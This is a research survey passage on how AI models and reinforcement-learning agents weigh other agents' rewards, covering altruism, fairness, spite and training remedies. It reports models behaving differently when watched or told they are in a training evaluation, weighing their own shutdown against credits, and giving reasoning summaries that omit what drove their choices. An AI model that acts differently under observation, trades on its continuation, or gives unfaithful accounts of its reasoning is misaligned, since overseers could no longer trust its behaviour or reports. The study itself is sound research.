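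The features clearly affect how much the model gives, but they may not represent altruism in the sense of a positive r. A dictator game with a fixed sum can't distinguish altruism from a preference for equality. Adding the direction moved giving towards an equal split, and some of the features made words such as "split" and "equal" more likely. The best evidence against altruism comes from the ultimatum game, where adding the direction also raised the smallest offer the model would accept. A responder with a higher r should accept smaller offers, because rejecting them hurts the proposer. A norm of equal sharing therefore explains both results better than a higher r does.

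### Separating terminal from instrumental concern

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) describes four experimental designs for telling whether an AI model's concern for another agent is terminal or instrumental.

| Design | If behaviour changes | If it doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Change whether helping can pay off later, for example by making choices public | Some of the help is instrumental | That payoff isn't the reason for helping |
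| Replace money with something of little later use, such as more agreeable tasks | Help with money may have been instrumental | Terminal concern is more likely |
| Describe the other agent differently, without changing how useful it is | Terminal concern plays a part | Nothing follows |
| Describe the other agent as more or less useful | Either kind of concern could be responsible | Instrumental concern is unlikely |

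Each design depends on an assumption about what the change does and doesn't affect, so Perrault and Wilder recommend using several together. They tested the designs on OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The tests used a fictional environment in which every model instance pays 10 credits a round for computing, and the operators shut down any instance whose balance falls below zero.

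In one type of choice, the model could either let another instance have 40 credits or take some amount for itself. The amount at which it is equally likely to do either, divided by 40, is r. A model that is indifferent between 20 credits for itself and 40 for the other instance has r = 0.5.

Other choices involved shutdown. A model with 9 credits could earn 1 more and survive, or accept being shut down so that the other instance got 10,000. In the reverse case, it could take 100 credits for itself and let the other be shut down. The researchers also found which tasks each model tended to choose. Sol, for example, preferred labelling data to tutoring, so they could test whether it would do more tutoring to spare another instance that work.

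**GPT Sol 5.6** had an r of 1 towards instances described as its "continuation" or "fork" and towards a different model with similar goals. Its r was lower towards other models. It gave more credits and more of the preferred tasks when its choices were public, so some of its help was instrumental.

The descriptions of the continuation and the fork were identical apart from that one word. Both said that the other instance had the same weights and context, including the present choice. Sol usually accepted being shut down to give a continuation 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. It was also most willing to give up preferred tasks for a continuation. Perrault and Wilder argue that the two are equally useful to Sol, so the difference points to terminal concern that depends on how close the other instance seems.

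But Sol may not regard its continuation as another agent. It had an r of 1 towards both instances when only credits were at stake, so how much it values the other's credits doesn't explain why it accepted shutdown for one and not the other. If it treats a continuation as itself, it loses little by being shut down while the continuation survives, and giving the continuation credits is like moving money between its own accounts. Sol was also willing to let the continuation be shut down for 100 credits, as it should be if it cares only about the total. Perrault and Wilder themselves note that AI agents may not draw a sharp line between themselves and others.

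**GLM 5.3** behaved much like Sol. It placed some value on keeping every kind of instance running, about as much in private as in public, which suggests some terminal concern. It also gave less similar models more credits and preferred tasks in public than in private, which suggests some instrumental concern.

**Claude Fable 5.1** had an r of about 1 towards nearly every other instance. It accepted its own shutdown to keep others running, refused to let others be shut down for credits, and nearly always took less agreeable tasks so that others could have better ones. Making its choices public changed them little. Perrault and Wilder conclude that its help is mostly not instrumental. The main exception was an instance that had spent its spare credits on video games. Fable was more willing to let the operators shut that instance down, so its concern for others seems to depend partly on whether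 it approves of how they use what they get.

### Role-play, framing and awareness of being tested

Experimenters can pay people, but the credits given to these models existed only in the prompt, so the results depend on whether the models acted as if the credits mattered. Perrault and Wilder suggest one alternative, training models to want a fictional currency. Nobody yet knows whether training or role-play better predicts how models behave in other settings.

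The models' choices changed greatly when the prompt described the environment as an evaluation used in training, run many times, in which each model's reward was the credits it accumulated. Sol and GLM became much more selfish. Fable began to favour its own copies over other models, and became more willing to let a copy be shut down for credits. Perrault and Wilder interpret Fable's behaviour as an attempt to maximise the total earned by models that behave as it does. The same model can therefore have an r near 1 or a much lower one, depending on how the prompt describes the task.

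Models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. Perrault and Wilder checked 400 responses from each model for any mention of an evaluation, a simulation or an artificial scenario.

| Share of responses mentioning a test | GLM 5.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 19% | 4% |
| Choices public | 27% | 5% |
| Told that it is an evaluation | 46% | 29% |

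Sol mentioned a test in only 4 of its 400 responses. The last row shows that most responses didn't mention a test even when the prompt had announced one, so the lack of a mention isn't evidence that the model was unaware of a test.

A model's stated reasons are an incomplete guide to why it behaves as it does. GLM's full reasoning was available, and most of its extra generosity in public came in responses that mentioned reputation or reciprocity. But it also treated the video-game player differently when allocating tasks, without clearly giving the gaming as a reason. For Sol, the researchers had only summaries of its reasoning, which barely mentioned several clear changes in its behaviour.

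Perrault and Wilder doubt that their results will predict what these models do in other settings. They expect future models to have more stable dispositions, because developers want agents that can work for long periods and deal with others whose interests differ from their own. They also warn against dismissing a model's behaviour as unreal because it has guessed what the prompt's writer wants. Language models make such guesses all the time, including when their actions have real consequences. A modeller who needs r for a working agent should therefore estimate it under the instructions the agent will have, with the kinds of partner it will meet, and check whether rewording the prompt changes the estimate.

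## Building and training agents with a stake in each other's rewards

A psychologist has to estimate how much someone cares about others, but a designer can choose it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. The reward that comes from the environment is the agent's payoff. To give the agent a stake in another agent's reward, the designer trains it on a mixture:

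training reward = own reward + r × the other's reward

The mixture plays the role of the agent's utility, and the learning algorithm doesn't have to change.

### One update, and what it needs

In the first maze example, Large could push the boulder aside (−1 for Large, 6 for Small) or leave it (0 and 4). Suppose r is 1 and an untrained Large does each half the time. Pushing then brings a training reward of 5 and leaving brings 4, so the average is 4.5. Most of the experiments below use policy-gradient methods, which adjust numbers that control how likely each action is. With one such number, θ, the update after each action is

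change in θ = learning rate × (training reward − average) × (how fast the log of the action's probability rises with θ)

With a learning rate of 0.1, one push changes θ by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, which raises the probability of pushing from 50% to 50.6%. At r = 0, the push brings a reward of −1, which is 0.5 below the average, so the same update rule lowers the probability to 49.4%.

The training program needs Small's reward as well as Large's. It also has to connect the push with the reward Small gets later, on reaching the flower, so in longer games the algorithm adds up discounted future rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, warn that if an agent has little influence on the other's reward, mixing in that reward mainly adds noise and slows learning. With many agents, the designer must also choose between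 the sum and the average of the others' rewards. If the designer uses the sum, an agent with r = 1 towards each of 100 others may ignore its own reward, because it is only one of 101 being added.

### Prosocial agents in stag hunts

In the earlier stag hunt, a selfish hunter went after the stag only if the other hunter was at least 75% likely to do the same. With a weight of r, the threshold is 3/(4 + 4r), which is 37.5% at r = 1. Peysakhovich and Lerer show how this affects learning. Each hunter starts with a belief about the other, makes the best response to it, and revises it after seeing what the other does. If both beliefs start above the hunters' thresholds, they settle on stag, and if both start below, they settle on hare. Otherwise the outcome depends on how each one learns. If every starting belief between 0 and 100% is equally likely, the chances are:

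| Hunters | Certain to settle on stag | Certain to settle on hare | Depends on how they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One selfish, one with r = 1 | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Both with r = 1 | 39% | 14% | 47% |

A designer who controls only one agent, and wants only that agent to do well, may still gain by giving it a stake in its partner's reward. When Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of agents on a simple stag hunt, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both so.

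The effect was less reliable in other games. When five agents were linked in a star, making the central one prosocial greatly increased the chance that all five would hunt stag. When every agent played with all the others, a single prosocial agent made little difference. In a game where everyone's payoff depended on the lowest effort any agent made, the group coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

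Two games on a small grid suggest why. In one, picking a young plant gave 1 point to the picker, while picking a ripe one gave 2 points to both players. One prosocial agent helped here, because agents moving at random often picked ripe plants by accident and discovered the benefit. In the other, a stag chased the nearest agent and hurt any agent that met it alone. Early in training, the chased agent usually met the stag without its partner. Even a prosocial agent learned to avoid the stag, because a positive r can't reinforce cooperation that the agents don't discover.

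### Inequity aversion over many steps

Social dilemmas are harder than a stag hunt, which already has a good equilibrium that the agents only have to find. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents on two games that later researchers have often reused. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns it no reward. In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples, so if agents pick an area bare, no apples grow there again. In both games, an apple gives a reward of 1, and an agent can punish another, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the other agent's by 50. Agents that learned only from their own rewards did badly in both games.

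Hughes and colleagues gave the agents Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion, but first they had to decide when one agent counts as being ahead of another. If agents compared only their latest rewards, two agents eating alternately would each seem ahead half the time. Each agent's standing is therefore a running total that fades:

standing now = decay × previous standing + latest reward

An agent's standing is a running total of its rewards that decays over time. With a decay factor of 0.9 per step, an apple adds 1 to the total when eaten and still counts for 0.35 ten steps later. The agent's training reward is its own reward, minus α times its average shortfall in standing relative to the other agents, minus β times its average lead over them. All agents can see everyone's standing.

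In Cleanup, groups of five agents that disliked being ahead solved the problem by having two members consistently clean. The dislike immediately penalised an agent that ate while others went without, and cleaning was the quickest way to reduce the penalty because it produced apples for the others. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared, so the preference seems to work by immediately penalising behaviour whose harm would otherwise come later.

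In Harvest, a dislike of being behind worked better than a dislike of being ahead, and one agent with it out of five was enough. That agent fined those that overharvested, and they learned to hold back. Each fine took 1 from the reward of the agent imposing it and 50 from its target's, so even mild envy made fining worthwhile. In this case, a negative weight on the rewards of those who were ahead raised the group's total reward, although the fines destroyed a lot of it. Agents that disliked being ahead could be exploited, and cooperation in Cleanup required nearly the whole group to share that preference.

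### Populations with mixed preferences

Real groups contain both selfish and generous people. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. Each agent had a target angle for social value orientation, and its training reward was

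own reward − w × the gap between the target angle and the actual angle

The actual angle is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. An agent with a reward of 4 when the others average 2 is at 27°, 18° short of a 45° target. If everybody's reward rises tenfold, the angle stays the same. An agent meets a 45° target when its reward equals the others' average, so the target is closer to inequity aversion than to a fixed r of 1, although the linear model also assigns 45° to r = 1.

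Every agent in a uniform population had the same target, while targets in mixed populations varied around an average. The table gives the average total reward per episode.

| Average target | Harvest, uniform | Harvest, mixed | Cleanup, uniform | Cleanup, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 588 | – | −10 | – |
| 15° | – | 553 | – | 0 |
| 30° | – | 659 | – | 2 |
| 45° | 666 | 764 | 1 | 6 |
| 60° | – | 861 | – | 319 |
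| 75° | – | 1,168 | – | 1,939 |
| 90° | 1,553 | – | 564 | – |

The mixed populations at 75° did best in Cleanup, but these figures are weak evidence that the mixture helped. The two kinds of population have the same average angle only at 45°, where the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The advantage at 75° could come from the average angle rather than the mixture. McKee and colleagues also chose w by testing altruistic populations, which may have favoured high angles.

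Another problem, which the totals don't show, is that most of the reward in the uniform altruistic populations went to a small proportion of the agents. Some agents still had to eat the apples, even though every agent wanted the others to have them.

### Altruism combined with fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, tried to achieve both a high total reward and a fair division of it. They used the CES function described earlier, with a = 0.7 as the weight on the other agent and p = 0.2. When the two agents have equal rewards, r = 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, so each values the other's reward more than its own. An agent's r falls to 1 only when it has about a third as much reward as its partner. Wei and colleagues applied the function to each agent's total future reward rather than the reward received so far, so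 an agent that was cleaning didn't count as badly off if it would get apples later.

Pairs of agents were trained on a harder version of Cleanup, in which half of all cleaning attempts failed. The table shows how many of ten runs ended with both agents cleaning regularly, and the total reward per step.

| Training reward | Runs in which both cleaned | Total reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 | 0.31 |
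| Average of both agents' rewards | 0 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 0.14 |
| Own reward only | 0 | 0.12 |

Agents that shared a reward always ended up with one cleaning and the other free riding, even though the pair would have produced more if both had cleaned. They had no reason to care which of them did the work. In further runs, stronger altruism increased the amount of cleaning and stronger fairness spread it more evenly. Wei and colleagues point out that their agents seldom punish free riders, and most of their experiments involved only two agents with the same preferences.

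### Caring without seeing the other's reward

All these methods give each agent access to other agents' rewards, which it would rarely have outside a simulation. A self-driving car can detect that another car is braking, but not how the other car's manufacturer scores the manoeuvre. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) train agents that never observe each other's rewards.

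1. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does.
2. It applies the same predictor to what another agent observed and did, which estimates what it would have received in the other's place.
3. It uses the estimate in an ordinary social preference, such as benevolence or inequity aversion.

The agents still need each other's observations and actions during training, but afterwards each one acts only on its own observations. The estimate can be used in the training reward, or it can change how strongly each action is reinforced without changing the reward. Inequity aversion worked only when the estimate was part of the training reward, but benevolence was generally safer when the estimate changed the strength of reinforcement instead.

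In one test, a door opened only if at least three of five agents pulled a lever at the same moment. Pulling reduced an agent's reward by 1, and each agent standing at the open door gained 10. The best possible total was 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, with three agents pulling and two at the door. Selfish agents never learned to pull and got 0, while the best self-referenced agents reached 17. The self-referenced agents had learned from their own exits that the door was worth 10, so they could recognise the benefit to another agent.

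In Cleanup with five agents, benevolent agents that saw the true rewards produced the most apples, about 1,530. But the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and one of them got nothing. Self-referenced agents with inequity aversion produced about 12% fewer apples, but each did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and ate roughly a fifth of the apples. Mohamed and colleagues compare these outcomes by Nash welfare, which is close to the geometric mean of the agents' rewards. If five agents get 300 each, their Nash welfare is 300. If four get 375 and one gets 0, the total is the same but Nash welfare is only 114. The benevolent group scored 70 and the self-referenced group scored 270.

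The self-referenced agents even outperformed inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards, probably because they also estimated each agent's future rewards. An agent that had just eaten therefore didn't seem far ahead of one whose cleaning would soon bring rewards. The agents that saw true rewards made no such estimates in the main comparison, so the estimates may explain the result better than self-reference does. When agents could see only part of the map, the estimates became misleading and the inequity-averse agents stopped cooperating, while the benevolent ones coped. In Harvest, agents that saw true rewards earned more in total, but one agent got nearly all of the extra apples.

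Mohamed and colleagues' method works best when all the agents want the same things. If they don't, each agent judges the others' welfare by its own tastes, much like the donors who preferred to give nicotine patches. In a version of Cleanup where two of the five agents valued apples twice as highly, agents that used their own tastes to estimate the others' rewards still cooperated, and they shared more evenly than agents that used the others' true rewards. Neither kind gave more apples to the agents that valued them more.

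### Helping an agent whose goal is unknown

A helper may not know the other agent's reward or goal. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) reward the helper for increasing the number of states the other agent can reach, because an agent with more options is more likely to get what it wants, whatever that is.

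The simplest measure of choice counts the states that the other agent, called the leader, can reach within a given number of steps. In one test, the leader can get to an apple only through a door, which stays open as long as the helper stands on a switch. If the leader can reach four positions with the door closed and nine with it open, the helper has a reason to stand on the switch, even without knowing that the leader wants the apple.

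Counting is impractical in large environments, so a second measure uses the entropy of the leader's future state, which is higher when that state is harder to predict. If the positions are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits with the door closed and 3.2 bits with it open. The calculation has to treat the helper's actions as given, or the helper could raise the score by moving unpredictably. A third measure, which takes less computation, uses only the entropy of the leader's next move.

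In three environments, these helpers did about as well as agents explicitly trained to cooperate, and sometimes better. However, an obvious weakness of the measures is that a leader walking straight to the apple is easy to predict, so its entropy is low even when the door is open. A helper trained this way could prefer a leader that wanders to one that has got what it wanted. Franzmeyer and colleagues report cases where more choice left the leader worse off. Widening another agent's options is a sensible default when its goal is unknown, but a helper that has inferred the goal should use it.

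### Which weights survive selection

Raising r isn't always good for the agent that has it. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with r = 0.5 that meets a selfish one gets nothing. Spite can be profitable, as it was for the firm that earned more because its selfish competitor knew the firm would flood the market. Evolutionary theorists ask which weights would spread if agents with higher payoffs had more descendants or imitators.

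Take the same two firms, with the price still 12 minus their total output. Each can be selfish or have a strength of spite of s = 1/3, and each knows which the other is. Your firm's profit is:

| | The other is selfish | The other has s = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| You are selfish | 16 | 13.0 |
| You have s = 1/3 | 17.3 | 13.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the firms choose preferences instead of actions. Whatever the other firm's preferences, each firm earns more if it is spiteful, because the other then cuts its output. When both are spiteful, both earn less than two selfish firms would.

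The result reverses if the agents' actions help each other. Suppose each agent's payoff is its effort × (12 − its own effort + half the other's effort). Two selfish agents get 64 each. If one of them has r = 1/3, it gets 64.3 and its selfish partner gets 66.9, because its extra effort encourages the partner to work harder too. If both have r = 1/3, each gets 67.5. Alex Possajennikov showed in 2000 that the stable weight in games of this form is

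r = κ/(2 − κ)

where κ is the effect of one unit of the other's action on the return to one's own. It is −1 for the firms and 0.5 for the agents that help each other, which gives r = −1/3 and r = 1/3.

Alger and Weibull, in *A generalization of Hamilton’s rules*, consider what happens if evolution selects rules of behaviour instead of single acts. They conclude that relatives in a social dilemma will then cooperate less than Hamilton's rule predicts when more effort by one reduces the other's incentive to make an effort, and more when it increases that incentive.

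These arguments assume that agents can see each other's preferences, since hidden spite can't make anyone back down. When preferences are private, Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, find that evolution favours a mixture of selfishness and a kind of morality. The moral part values an action by what would happen if the other agent did the same. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a weight of k on the moral part, defecting against a cooperator is worth (1 − k) × 5 + k × 1 and cooperating is worth 3, so the agent cooperates if k is above 1/2. Such an agent doesn't need to value the other's payoff at all. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that when agents choose whom to play with, neither selfish agents nor those that maximise the total payoff win in every game.

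### When a simple agent beats a spiteful one

A firm can also protect itself from a spiteful competitor by ignoring it. If one firm always produces 4, the amount two selfish firms would each produce, a competitor with s = 1/3 produces more than 4 and earns 15.6, when it could have earned 16 by producing 4. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, 2022) shows that once agents can commit to fixed actions, spite and altruism are no longer the only stable outcomes. If working out a best response lowers an agent's payoff even slightly, the only stable strategy in a single game is to play the selfish equilibrium action without calculating a response.

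An agent that relies on fixed actions needs a separate one for each game it faces, and learning them also takes effort. It can instead use a single weight r in every game. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents that divided their time between two games, with a penalty for each separate rule an agent used. When the penalty was high enough, agents with a utility function took over, and their weights were usually positive when the games rewarded altruism and negative when they rewarded spite.

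An environment can select for spite even when most of its games are harmless. When one game had strong harmful effects (κ = −0.75) and the other had weak helpful ones (κ = 0.05), the population became spiteful even if only about a tenth of its games were harmful.

These results required the penalty for each rule to be at least 100 times the fixed penalty for working out best responses. DiGiovanni and colleagues concede that this may look unrealistic, but argue that the penalty for rules recurs because agents must learn a new one for every situation. They suggest that the same could happen in AI training, because developers often penalise complex strategies and neural networks tend to learn simple ones. They have not tested this on trained networks.

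### How training can produce spite by accident

A developer might create a spiteful agent without choosing a negative r. Besides commitment, Macé and colleagues describe three ways this could happen.

First, an agent may benefit directly from harming others. If a developer keeps the agents that score highest relative to the rest, an agent can improve its position by lowering another agent's score. Suppose the developer ranks each of n agents by its own score minus the average score of the others. Each agent's training reward then has s = 1/(n − 1), the level at which the game becomes zero-sum. With two agents s is 1, and with eleven it is 0.1.

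Tasks that are zero-sum from the start create a subtler problem. The other agent's payoff is always the negative of one's own, so an agent with spite of strength s has a utility of

own − s × (−own) = (1 + s) × own

It makes the same choices as a selfish agent, whatever s is. Training on such tasks can't distinguish a wish to win from a wish to see the other lose, and the difference appears only in later situations where both could gain.

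Second, an agent may copy spite from people. If the demonstrators retaliate even when they gain nothing from it, an agent that learns to value retaliation for its own sake will imitate them accurately. People do take revenge on strangers they will never meet again, and negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict with the other side's.

Third, a habit of punishing defection may be useful in training but generalise badly. Agents trained together might cooperate because each threatens never to cooperate again after a single defection. If no agent defects during training, none carries out the threat, so training never corrects its harshness. The agents may also come to value punishment for its own sake, since that is simpler than working out when it will deter.

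### Remedies and their price

Macé and colleagues propose changes to the reward and the training data. Developers could give agents some reward for benefiting others, select them on absolute instead of relative scores, and search for situations in which agents cause needless harm so they can penalise it. They could also replace zero-sum tasks with other tasks that teach the same skills, tell human demonstrators how to behave in conflicts, and filter out examples of pointless retaliation.

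Some of these changes would remove things developers want. Zero-sum games teach strategy effectively, and some safety methods depend on them. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. An agent that never punishes is also easy to exploit. Developers therefore need a test that separates punishment meant to deter from harm done for its own sake, and Macé and colleagues say that such tests have yet to be developed.

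As the bargaining example showed, a less spiteful system may get worse deals. Macé and colleagues have a second reply to this objection. They expect these measures to matter most when developers have failed to give a system the goals they intended. If such a system gets worse deals, its developers lose little, and they still benefit from fewer destructive conflicts. This reply is weaker for a system that does share its developers' goals. It also assumes that developers who can't control a system's other goals can still influence how spiteful it is. Macé and colleagues aren't confident of that, and say it depends on whether motives formed early in training last.

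The scoring rule in a tournament between AI agents can reward spite, but it can be changed. Caspar Oesterheld explains the problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Usually, every strategy plays every other one and the highest-ranked are rewarded. Suppose your strategy has 300 points and a competitor's has 310. If yours can give up 1 point to lower the competitor's score by 100, it moves ahead by 299 to 210, even though both have lost points.

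Oesterheld's solution is to split the entrants into two groups. Each strategy plays only against the other group, but the organisers rank it only within its own. Nobody then gains by harming an opponent, because opponents never compete for the same place. The tournament does produce less information, since with 40 entrants each strategy meets 20 opponents instead of 39. The incentive to harm opponents can also return if outsiders combine the two groups' scores into one table and people care about the result, so the organisers may have to publish less detail.

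Oesterheld thinks the problem is probably small in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, where an agent has few ways to harm others without losing much itself, and larger in complex games. A developer choosing between trained agents could use the same split by testing each candidate with partners that aren't competing with it for selection.

### Checks on a trained agent

1. Report every agent's own reward, averaged over many episodes. The training reward can rise just because r has, and a high total may conceal an agent that does all the work for nothing. The averaging matters because a single episode can't show whether agents take turns. If two agents alternate between 10 and 0, each averages 5, but if the roles are fixed, one averages 10 and the other 0. The lowest average and Nash welfare both reveal the difference.

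2. Replace one agent with a selfish one and let the newcomer keep learning. If it ends up with more than the agent it replaced while the others get less, the group is exploitable. Hughes and colleagues' agents that disliked being ahead would probably fail this test. Lowering r for everyone would make them safer but could also end their cooperation, so a better remedy may be a weight that falls when a partner doesn't cooperate. Peysakhovich and Lerer likewise recommend conditional cooperation in social dilemmas.

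3. Test the agent with partners from separate training runs. Agents that learn together may settle into fixed roles, and McKee and colleagues describe agents that do the group's unpaid work regardless of who else is present. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) points out that an agent unable to adapt to new partners will miss chances to cooperate. Repeating the whole training with a new random seed doesn't test for this, because the agents in the new group have also learned together.
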